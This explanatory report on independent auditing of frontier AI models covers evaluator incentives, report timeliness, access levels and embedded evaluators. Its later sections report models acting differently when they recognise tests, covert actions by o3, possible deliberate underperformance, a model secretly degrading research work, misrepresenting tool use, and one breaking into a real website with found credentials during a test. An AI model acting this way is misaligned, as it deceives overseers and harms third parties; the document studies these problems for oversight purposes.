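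But the developer can still change what access it offers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reported that month that the company had named no partner and set no terms for that testing. Transluce says the access it received in November is not comparable to an employee's. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) quotes several critics who think the company has fallen well short of the promise. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

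### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They published their objections on 8 October in a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company described a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

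The researchers give a different account. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details. NPR reports that he was OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organisations investigating the Hugging Face attack. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

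It is unclear from the public evidence who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, and outsiders have not seen the messages. Both accounts could be partly true, because a rule written to protect company secrets may also forbid telling an evaluator something they need to know.

Whichever account is correct, the case matters to readers of evaluations because evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". An employee who is unsure which conversations could get them fired will probably say less. The researchers fear that what the company has said about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement.

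OpenAI's November arrangements remove some of the uncertainty by approving certain employees in advance to speak with Apollo's team. If anyone else contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo can also ask to speak to more people. These terms protect approved employees from accusations of talking to the wrong person, but they give an employee who knows something embarrassing about the company a good reason to keep quiet. A better rule would let any employee speak to an evaluator who has accepted the company's security terms, and would forbid retaliation for doing so.

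### Remedies

Licensing is the most familiar remedy, and the FRONTIER Act would apply it to IVOs. But certification did not stop auditors in the Gujarat experiment from filing false readings, though all of them were certified. The accounting firms that sign poor SOC 2 reports also belong to a licensed profession. A licence excludes plainly unqualified people, but it deters bad work only if someone checks the work and is willing to revoke the licence. Because there are so few capable AI evaluators, a regulator would hesitate to ban one.

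Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same factory did not help enough either. Rotation keeps examiners from growing too close to a client, but it also forces them to keep looking for new clients, who may prefer a lenient examiner. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the US securities regulator supported mandatory rotation for company auditors in 2002, without success.

**Assignment by a regulator** removes the developer's choice. Random assignment needs enough examiners who can do one another's jobs, and frontier AI does not have them yet. If only METR could investigate a certain kind of incident, a lottery would be pointless. A more practical version would let the developer choose an examiner from a list, but the appointment would last three years and the developer could not end it over an unwelcome finding. The regulator would also have to guarantee access for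 the whole period, or the developer could punish the examiner by withholding it.

Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform, in any country, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of private auditors. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* describes how the researchers later promoted their results to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

**Pooled fees** would be easier to introduce. A regulator could charge each frontier developer according to its revenue and pay examiners from the fund, at a fixed rate that covered thorough work. Customers could also pay, as in the group of forty banks described earlier. A study of credit ratings by Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, gives some support for this. It compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed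 more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. A more limited step is to make the developer pay the whole fee in advance, like the upfront payments that New York's attorney general negotiated with the rating agencies in 2008. The examiner then couldn't lose the fee over an unfavorable report, though it could still lose the next contract.

Re-checks are the part of the Gujarat reform that would carry over best to AI. An evaluator could give a second organisation its questions, settings and scores, and the second could rerun a random fifth of the tests. This is easier than returning to a factory, where emissions may have changed since the first visit, if the developer keeps the tested version of the model available. The same model's answers can vary between runs, so the second organisation would have to compare failure rates rather than single responses.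 Like Gujarat's engineering colleges, it should not be competing for the original work, so a university or government laboratory would be suitable.

A second organisation that repeats the tests can find wrong results, but not tests that were left out. If the developer kept its internal models out of the examination, the second organisation could confirm every score and never learn about them. Someone other than the developer therefore has to set at least a minimum scope, as the US government does under FedRAMP. Gujarat's bonus for accuracy would also work poorly for AI evaluations. A pollution reading has a right answer, but researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model might deceive its users. Evaluators paid to match a second evaluator's results would tend to choose conventional tests.

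Liability would let a customer who relied on a careless report recover some of its loss. It would also give examiners a reason to refuse impossible deadlines. But an examiner with $5 million in the bank could cover almost none of the losses from a billion-dollar disaster. Unlimited liability could ruin such an examiner, but the FRONTIER Act's immunity protects examiners too much. Liability for gross negligence, capped at several times the examiner's fee, would be more sensible.

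The cap can be lower if someone re-checks the work more often. Suppose an evaluator could keep a $1 million contract by softening one finding, and a re-check would certainly expose it. If one report in five is re-checked, the penalty has to exceed $5 million for softening the finding to lose money on average. If every second report is re-checked, just over $2 million is enough, and a small evaluator has a better chance of surviving that penalty or insuring against it.

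## Can one examination serve many readers when models and uses keep changing?

An honest report can still describe something other than what its reader uses. One examination can serve many readers only if the property it examines is the same for all of them and doesn't change before they can read the report and act on it. The lock on a data centre's door meets this condition, because it protects every customer's files and, if it worked in March, it probably works in June. A model's accuracy on Polish loan applications matters only to customers that use it for them, and the finding holds only until the developer replaces the model.

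### How cloud reports deal with differences and delays

Cloud services also change, and customers use them differently, so accountants state the limits of each report.

Shared audit reports start by stating the period they cover. According to AWS's customer FAQ, *SOC*, each AWS SOC 2 report covers the twelve months ending on 31 March or 30 September and comes out about nine or ten weeks later. AWS's *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (2026) announced reports on 188 services for the year to 31 March 2026. A customer reading one of these reports in early November would learn how the controls had worked at least seven months earlier.

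To cover the gap, AWS publishes a monthly letter stating that it still maintains the controls its auditors examined. *Understanding Bridge Letters for SOC 2*, a guide from the accounting firm Sensiba, points out that such letters come from the provider rather than the auditor and that nobody has verified them. They are better than nothing for the customer, but they don't replace an examination.

A SOC report also lists the controls that customers must operate themselves, as Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* explains. For AWS, these include managing who has access, encrypting data and configuring firewalls, according to *Learning from the AWS SOC 2 Report*, a guide from Secureframe, which sells compliance software.

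Finally, the provider's managers can choose whether the examination includes their subcontractors (AICPA comparison on the US Department of Labor website, 2022). If they leave a subcontractor out, the report describes the subcontractor's work and the controls it should have, but the examiner does not test those controls. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* calls this the carve-out method.

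METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) shows how these limits can combine in one report. It covers the platform on which METR tests AI models, so a developer might read it before trusting METR with an unreleased model. The examiner's opinion concerns the design of the controls as of 1 August 2025, but the examiner signed it four and a half months later, on 16 December. The platform runs on AWS, which the examination left out, so the opinion holds only if AWS applied the controls that METR assumed. METR checks AWS by reading AWS's reports at least once a year. The examiner also warns that the description serves the "common needs" of many readers and may omit something that matters to one of them.

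This works for cloud services because the customer's share of the job is fairly well defined, and an engineer can check a firewall. With a frontier model, most of the behaviour customers want to know about varies from one customer to another.

### Which findings transfer from one reader to another

| Property | Who can rely on one finding | Why | What makes the finding out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
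| **Security of model weights** | All readers | A theft of the weights could harm any of them | New storage sites, new permissions or a break-in |
| **The developer's governance** | All readers | They all depend on the same managers and procedures | A reorganisation or a change of policy |
| **Dangerous capabilities** | All readers, for the version tested | The underlying model is the same for everyone | A new version, or a better method of drawing out its abilities |
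| **Safeguards against misuse** | Some readers | Different customers can have different restrictions | Any change to the filters or to who is exempt from them |
| **Reliability on one customer's task** | None except that customer | Documents, languages and the cost of a mistake all differ | A new version, or a change in the customer's documents |
| **Behaviour with a customer's own tools and instructions** | None, unless several customers use the same set-up | Tools and instructions change what the model does and what it can damage | A change by either the developer or the customer |

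The audit findings that apply to every reader are about the developer's procedures and catastrophic risk, so a bank would still have to measure for itself how often the model misreads its loan files.

Even the findings marked "all readers" have limits. Customers can reach Anthropic's models through platforms that Amazon and Google operate, so an examination of weight security has to cover any copies held there. A test for dangerous capabilities proves more when the model succeeds than when it fails. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic's Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows, which is enough to show any reader that the model can do it. If the model had failed, a more skilful tester or a customer with better tools might still have succeeded.

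Findings about safeguards are hard to share because customers may not all have the same safeguards or reach the same model. Axios reports that OpenAI gives vetted security researchers and partners unrestricted access to its models for cybersecurity work, and that Anthropic is developing a similar programme. A finding that the filters stop nearly every request for help with a cyberattack does not apply to these users. Ordinary customers may not get the model they asked for either. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it set the safeguards to pass queries on some topics to an older model, Opus 4.8. A bank that asked Fable 5 about a security flaw could therefore get an answer from a model that the report on Fable 5 did not cover.

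Findings about a particular set-up can apply to many customers if they buy the same finished product. Fifty credit unions that use one company's loan software, with the same instructions and tools, could share an examination of that software. Each would still have to check any settings it had changed.

### A six-monthly report on one developer's models

Suppose an examiner had reported on Anthropic's Opus models on a timetable like AWS's. Every six months, the examiner would have tested the newest Opus model on sale at the end of the review period and published the results two months later.

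Anthropic's *Release notes* give the launch dates up to 1 September 2026. Later launch dates can be worked out from its *Model deprecations*, which sets the earliest retirement date of each new 2026 model a year after launch. For example, Anthropic lists Opus 4.6 as released on 5 February 2026 and not retiring before 5 February 2027.

| Date | Event | Model in the latest report | Newest Opus model on sale |
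|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Readers have the November 2025 report | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
| 5 February | Anthropic releases Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.6 |
| 31 March | Review period ends with tests of Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.6 |
| 16 April | Anthropic releases Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.7 |
| 28 May | Anthropic releases Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.8 |
| 31 May | Examiner publishes its report | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 |
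| 24 July | Anthropic releases Opus 5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5 |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5.5 |
| 30 September | Review period ends with tests of Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5.5 |
| 30 November | Examiner publishes its report | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |

Between 1 January and 5 December, the latest report would have described the newest Opus model on 6 of 339 days. The first report on a Fable model would have arrived on 30 November, three weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, but it would have described Fable 5.1.

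The delay in publishing reports matters more than how often they are published. From February to September, Anthropic released a new Opus model every 57 days on average, while each report took 61 days to appear. Publishing every quarter with the same delay would not have added any days on which the report was up to date.

However, a bank may still be using a superseded model. Anthropic still offered Opus 4.6 in early December, so a bank that stayed with it would have had a relevant report from 31 May onwards. The bank would have missed the improvements in four later models, some of which may have been safer. It also could not stay indefinitely, because Anthropic promises only 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model.

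The retirement of Opus 4.1 shows how this could go wrong. On 5 June Anthropic announced that the model would retire on 5 August and recommended Opus 4.8 as the replacement. The imaginary examiner never tested Opus 4.8, because it became the newest model after one review period ended and was superseded before the next one ended. A bank that wanted a report on its next model would have had to choose Opus 4.6, against Anthropic's advice. Retirement dates could also differ on Amazon's and Google's platforms, so two readers of one report might have to stop using the same model at different times.

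### Keeping a report up to date

**A report on each version** is the most direct remedy. Anthropic's list includes 16 models from 2026, so examining them all at $1 million each would cost $16 million. A large developer could afford that, but no Opus model from 4.6 to 5 stayed the newest for as long as a three-month examination would take.

Examiners should therefore put slow and fast work on separate schedules. They could examine weight security and governance once or twice a year and run a standard set of tests on each new version within two weeks. On that schedule, readers in the Opus example would have had results for the newest model on 269 days instead of 6. Some work could also serve two models. For example, Fable 5 is a public version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards, so one test of the underlying abilities might be enough for both.

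Version numbers do not capture every change, though. Soon after Fable 5's launch, users objected that it did worse work on some AI research without telling them. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic revised the restriction behind this so that the model would either refuse openly or hand the task to a weaker model, and would notify the user. An audit report from launch week would have been outdated after that revision, even though the model's name had not changed.

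*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed from one model to the next, although the largest changes tended to come with new models. OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions during this time, so the figures do not show what caused the variation. Customers cannot identify the cause either, because they see only that the behaviour has changed.

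**A rule on substantial change** could tie the report's expiry to test results like those from the bank's comparison of two versions on its 500 applications. Suppose the safeguards failed 20 of 2,000 tests in the original examination. The examiner keeps those tests secret and repeats them after each change. If the true failure rate is still 1 percent, more than 30 failures will occur in only about one in 75 repeats of the full set, so the safeguards finding would expire if the count exceeded 30. The rule should apply to each finding separately, because a new filter can invalidate the safeguards result without affecting what the report established about the security of the model's weights.

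Such a rule detects only changes in what the examiner originally tested. A new version could pass all 2,000 tests and still fail in a way nobody had thought of.

**Continuous monitoring** looks for those failures in actual use. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Before a release, they took conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour to forecast its rate after release. They then ran the same count on real conversations with the released model. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. In the worst forecast for GPT-5.4, they predicted that the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

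If developers published such forecasts before each release and let an examiner check them afterwards, readers would learn how far to trust the next ones. But the ChatGPT study left out business accounts, traffic from customers' own software and conversations with attached files. The bank's loan applications would fall into at least one of those groups, so the bank would have to monitor its own use or ask the developer for a separate count.

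Monitoring also catches the first failure too late to protect anyone it harms. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, made a related objection to checking random conversations, telling Krywko that it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". Examiners therefore still need to test models before release, which poses a difficulty that cloud auditors do not face.

### Models that can recognise a test

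Unlike a firewall, a frontier model may be able to tell a test from real use, and it may behave differently as a result. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) compares the problem to the software that some carmakers used to recognise when a car was undergoing an emissions test and reduce pollution only then. Carmakers have to install such software on purpose, but the paper argues that a model can learn similar behaviour from ordinary training pressure. It concludes that evaluators should now assume some probability that the model is trying to detect the test.

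Models are good at telling tests from real use when asked directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the exchange served a genuine need. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test transcript was rated as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

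The general result is more reliable than the exact ranking. The real transcripts came from public sources, which may not resemble a developer's traffic, and the style of the model that wrote the replies affected the scores. A model could also lie about what it had noticed.

Williams and colleagues got a starker result with more conventional tests. When they asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled as tests 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from each group of standard tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. The clues were often plain, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution". GPT-5.2 identified tests less often when it wasn't asked to. In tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developer intends), it reasoned that it was under evaluation in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of samples, depending on the type of test.

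Several system cards from 2026, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, describe models speculating during tests that they might be in one. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) notes this behaviour in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark. Models' written output also understates how often they detect tests. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic found written signs of awareness in 0.8 percent of cases, but unwritten signs in the model's internal activity in 6.5 percent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, likewise warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

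At least one experiment shows that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of o3, an older OpenAI model, during tests designed to tempt it into covert actions such as hiding information. Removing passages about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it sells evaluations and is arguing here for more access, but the experiment is good evidence that o3 behaved better when it was aware of being tested.

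A reader cannot correct for this by doubling the failure rate in a report, because the effect will differ between models and tests, and it can go the other way. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it believes that nothing there has real consequences. It may also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly. The Beam report notes that some suspicion is useful for safeguards, because a model that recognises an attempt to talk it out of its rules can refuse.

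### Whether more examiners would help

If ten organisations examine a model separately, one may notice what the others missed. That advantage mostly disappears if the model recognises all ten sets of tests. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that telling models they were serving real users did not convince them. Models of every family and size in the study apparently recognised the tests from the wording of the prompts. Ten examiners who write prompts in the same artificial style would all have this problem.

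The customers' real work is harder for a model to recognise as a test. Suppose a model has a fault that appears in one real case in a thousand, but never when the model recognises a test. Ten examiners run 1,000 standard tests each, and the model recognises 99 percent of them. Only 100 of the 10,000 tests could reveal the fault, so the ten examiners together have about a 10 percent chance of seeing it.

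Suppose one bank runs 1,000 real loan applications. In the OpenAI study, the rate at which GPT-5.2 called replayed conversations tests was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate for real ones, so it was at most about 14 percent. If the model also takes 14 percent of the applications for tests, the other 860 could reveal the fault, and the bank has about a 58 percent chance of seeing it. This calculation makes the deliberately severe assumption that a model always hides its fault when it thinks it is being tested, but a weaker assumption would still favour the bank.

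Customers can therefore contribute cases from their own work, which another professional examiner cannot, without all becoming examiners themselves. The group of forty banks described earlier could have its evaluators replay members' disguised applications on each new version of the model. The disguised applications would have to look real, because obviously fake names would reveal the test to the model.

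Outsiders such as universities can make rough forecasts from public conversations, without customers' files or developers' records. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts missed the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They were right about which of two models was better 63.9 percent of the time.

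Replaying real work is harder when the model acts through tools, because the examiner can't let an untested model change a bank's live accounts. OpenAI had a second model imitate the tools' responses for its employees' coding work. When the imitating model had little information, another model mistook its output for the real record only 11.6 percent of the time. When it had the original code, past responses and read-only access to the network, that rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce. Only someone with the customer's systems and records could build an equally convincing copy of its set-up.

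Testing a model on customers' real work will seldom reveal the rarest dangers. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million, and a bank's files do not contain requests for help building a biological weapon. Examiners have to stage tests for these dangers, and a model that can detect one examiner's staged tests may well detect another's. More examiners would help with this mainly if some of them could also study the model's internal activity.

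## How much access does an examiner need, and who can safely have it?

To study a model's internal activity, an examiner needs access that could also help someone copy the model or misuse it. Giving an examiner only a customer's access is much safer, but the examiner will find less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers who see only a model's answers can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts users might type. Such tests have also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

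Even a small addition to ordinary access can expose a secret. Before a language model picks its next word, it scores every word in its vocabulary. Suppose a tester can see these scores, and the model computes 100,000 of them from 8,000 internal numbers, each score being a fixed weighted sum of those numbers. At most 8,000 sets of scores can be independent, and any others are combinations of those. A tester who collects 10,000 sets and counts the independent ones therefore learns the figure 8,000, which is part of the model's confidential design. Charnock and colleagues cite research on attacks of this kind.

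Other requests carry more obvious risks. Evaluators often ask for a version of the model without safety training, to see what it could do if its safeguards failed, and a dishonest evaluator could use that version to plan a cyberattack. Honest evaluators can also cause damage by accident. OpenAI has described a test by the outside evaluator Irregular in which models had to find hidden information in a simulated environment. A configuration error gave the models access to the internet, and the fictional target's name happened to match a real domain. A model broke into the real website and, according to Irregular, found and used credentials for it. Such an accident would be more likely if a thousand banks each ran tests like this.

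### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues suggest matching access to the conclusion readers need. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditors see more of the company, stay longer and take less on trust.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time** | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
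| **Access to models** | Several versions through an interface, with filters on or off | Some internal workings, and samples of training and testing logs | Full internal access to all models, training data and detailed records of computing | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and the hardware itself |
| **Access to the company** | Written statements and interviews with key staff | Safety documents, records of decisions, past incidents and staff from several departments | Any system, process or decision, and all relevant staff | The same, with short-notice inspections by several independent teams |
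| **What auditors assume** | The developer's statements are largely true | The samples are representative and the developer is not actively deceiving them | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The developer may be trying hard to cheat |
| **What they can find** | Obvious dangerous abilities and glaring gaps | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked results | Most concealment and any major undisclosed training run | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
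| **When feasible (January 2026 estimate)** | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

Suppose a developer claims that it never uses a new model internally until its safety team has tested it. At AAL-1, the auditors read the policy, ask the safety team about it and report that they found no contradiction. At AAL-2, they compare the date each model was tested with the date staff first used it, for only a sample of models. If the developer broke its rule with one of twenty models, auditors who check five at random have a 25 percent chance of including that one.

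At AAL-3, the auditors watch as the developer deploys each new model. They also compare the computing power available to the developer with the amount its declared work would have needed, which Brundage and colleagues call compute accounting. If a tenth of the total is unexplained, the developer may have trained a model it did not declare. At AAL-4, the auditors also consider that the developer may have faked the accounts, so they inspect the chips and take some apart to look for tampering.

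Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which they regarded in January 2026 as the best anyone had achieved, as a minimum for frontier AI in general. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as those that had produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the previous year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and they imagine it being used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

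A bank can manage without that much certainty, but it should be wary of relying on AAL-1. Auditors at that level depend on the developer's statements about itself, so they would learn little about who had opened the loan files. Auditors at AAL-2 could look for gaps between policy and practice and for basic security failures, but neither level is reliable against fraud.

A single level can also hide an uneven examination. Auditors might study a model's internal workings for a year without meeting anyone who decides when to release it. Describing each part of access separately makes such gaps easier to see.

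### Model access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time to test it, then combine the three into Access Levels (ALs). The ALs describe only what evaluators receive when they test for dangerous capabilities. Unlike the AALs, they do not rate how far readers can trust the result.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model access** | Answers and written reasoning, from several versions, including some without safety training or filters | Adds further training on the evaluator's own data, the probabilities of words and the filters' responses | Adds full access to internal activity and filters, and control over the goal of further training |
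| **Information** | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, tools, brief statements about internal tests and a fairly full account of safeguards | Adds technical settings and a detailed description of internal test methods | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and the thresholds at which filters act |
| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
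| **When it might suit** | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |
| **Standard in the EU code** | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

The probabilities available at AL2 can save an evaluator a lot of work. Suppose a model answers each loan application with one word, "approve" or "refuse", and an evaluator wants to know how often it would refuse a particular applicant. An evaluator who sees only the answers has to submit the same application repeatedly. If the true rate is 3 percent, estimating it to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence takes about 1,100 attempts. An evaluator who sees the probabilities can read the rate from a single run. This works less well if the model writes out its reasoning first, because the probability of refusal then depends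 on what it writes.

More of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. Charnock and colleagues think a backdoor would remain very hard to find through an interface even if evaluators had the entire training dataset. Having many internal reports is of little use to evaluators with only four days left. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. More time also has a drawback, because the developer may change the model during testing.

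Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not list what that includes. It refers to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods, which Charnock and colleagues match to their three access levels. They read AL1 as the minimum that signatories must provide, and think the leading developers could already provide AL2. They accept that others may interpret the code differently, and warn that following best practice does not guarantee compliance. The European Commission, which enforces the law behind the code, may ask for more under its own powers.

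The two frameworks define "black-box" access differently. Brundage and colleagues include the model's scores for possible next words in the black-box access of AAL-1, while Charnock and colleagues classify those scores as grey-box access, between black-box and white-box. A contract should therefore list exactly what the evaluator will get and for how long.

### The argument for looking inside the model

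Charnock and colleagues put white-box access in their highest level partly because they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it on a model whose developer keeps the weights private. Four months later, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), a post written with Brundage's think tank AVERI, argued that evaluators already needed it. A good result from testing a model through an interface may show only how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested, even if its written reasoning doesn't mention this.

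White-box access lets an evaluator look for the suspicion itself. One simple method works as follows:

1. The evaluator runs the model on a set of obvious tests and a set of real conversations, and records its internal activity as long lists of numbers.
2. The evaluator subtracts the average list for real conversations from the average list for tests. The difference, *v*, is a direction that separates the two.
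3. For a new case with internal activity *a*, the evaluator multiplies each number in *a* by the matching number in *v* and adds up the results. A high total suggests that the model is treating the case as a test.
4. To see whether this matters, the evaluator replaces *a* with *a* − *kv* while the model is running, where *k* sets the strength of the change, and watches whether the model behaves differently.

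Changing a model's internal activity in this way is called steering. When Anthropic suppressed internal signs of test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. Anthropic also used a technique that translates internal activity into ordinary language, and found signs of test awareness in 16 percent of cases where the model had written nothing about being tested.

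Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to receive at least the model's raw reasoning and intermediate activity, the ability to train it further, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants them to receive the equivalent of any other access the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it. Apollo proposes that European guidelines treat deep access as the state of the art under the code. It therefore disagrees with Charnock and colleagues about the present standard, though both agree that looking inside the model improves the evidence.

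The equal-access rule is attractive because a developer can hardly call a method too dangerous or impractical if its own staff use it every week. But a careless developer that never studies its models' internal activity would owe its evaluators no tools for doing so, even though evaluators need the most access in such cases. A cautious developer might also put off building such tools to avoid having to share them. Apollo's fixed minimum partly solves this problem.

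In September, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised a different concern, which was how to ensure that outside evaluators' access produces useful results. The distinction between access and evidence applies to the method above. If the real conversations contain typing errors and the tests don't, *v* may partly measure spelling. The evaluator has to try *v* on tests with typing errors and real conversations without them before drawing conclusions about awareness. Steering needs a similar check, because interfering with a model may simply make it work badly. The evaluator could apply a random change of the same size and see whether it causes as much misbehaviour.

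A bank therefore learns very little from a press release about "employee-like access" until the evaluators explain what they did with that access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Evaluators can also show which findings depend on confidential material. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each place in its review where this material influenced its conclusions. Readers couldn't check the material, but they could see how much of the review they had to take on trust.

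Apollo's argument still stands, because an evaluator can't measure internal activity without access, however good the method. But access alone isn't evidence that anyone has measured it well.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Before the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release, though OpenAI, for example, gave them secure access to early versions of GPT-5. Apollo Research objects that some of the worst dangers can arise long before release, while a company's staff use the model internally, and that many dangers depend on the procedures around the model.

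In September 2026, several developers promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, which would let them observe models during training and speak directly to staff. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Many details were still undecided, and Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, although Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better.

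A six-person METR team began work at Anthropic in October. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

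OpenAI's November agreements divide the work by subject. Those with Apollo, METR and Transluce cover the following:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
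| **Access** | Internal tools and staff, much like an employee | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| **Main limit** | Redactions in agreed categories | Access only for the agreed questions | Only that run in the first phase | OpenAI decides on requests for more |

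In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and the developer's system rewards good results. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo will examine four claims, including that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their safeguards and that the models have not tried to do so during internal use. METR can set its own priorities within the training run and change its searches as it learns more, which is useful because nobody knows in advance what misbehaviour to look for.

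These arrangements give evaluators much more than an interface. Apollo's four months at OpenAI come close to AAL-2 on one subject, while Transluce's six weeks are shorter than that level requires. METR's position at Anthropic probably comes closest to AAL-3, but that level also requires several auditing organisations, a multi-year commitment and an oversight body that can inspect the audit. Critics are right that OpenAI has provided less than employee-like access, since an employee who notices something odd in another training run can usually ask a colleague.

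It is too early to know what the evaluators will find. Transluce does not expect its work to replace other kinds of oversight.

### Examining a model without taking a copy

Developers can let an evaluator learn from a model without handing over the weights. The methods differ in what they hide and from whom.

**On-site review** is the simplest option. The evaluators work at the developer's offices on supervised devices, and the developer can show the most sensitive records to only two or three of them. In company takeovers, a similar group called a clean team reads a rival's secrets and passes on conclusions that don't reveal them. Here, a clean team might read the full list of training data and tell the other evaluators only whether it contains material on biological weapons.

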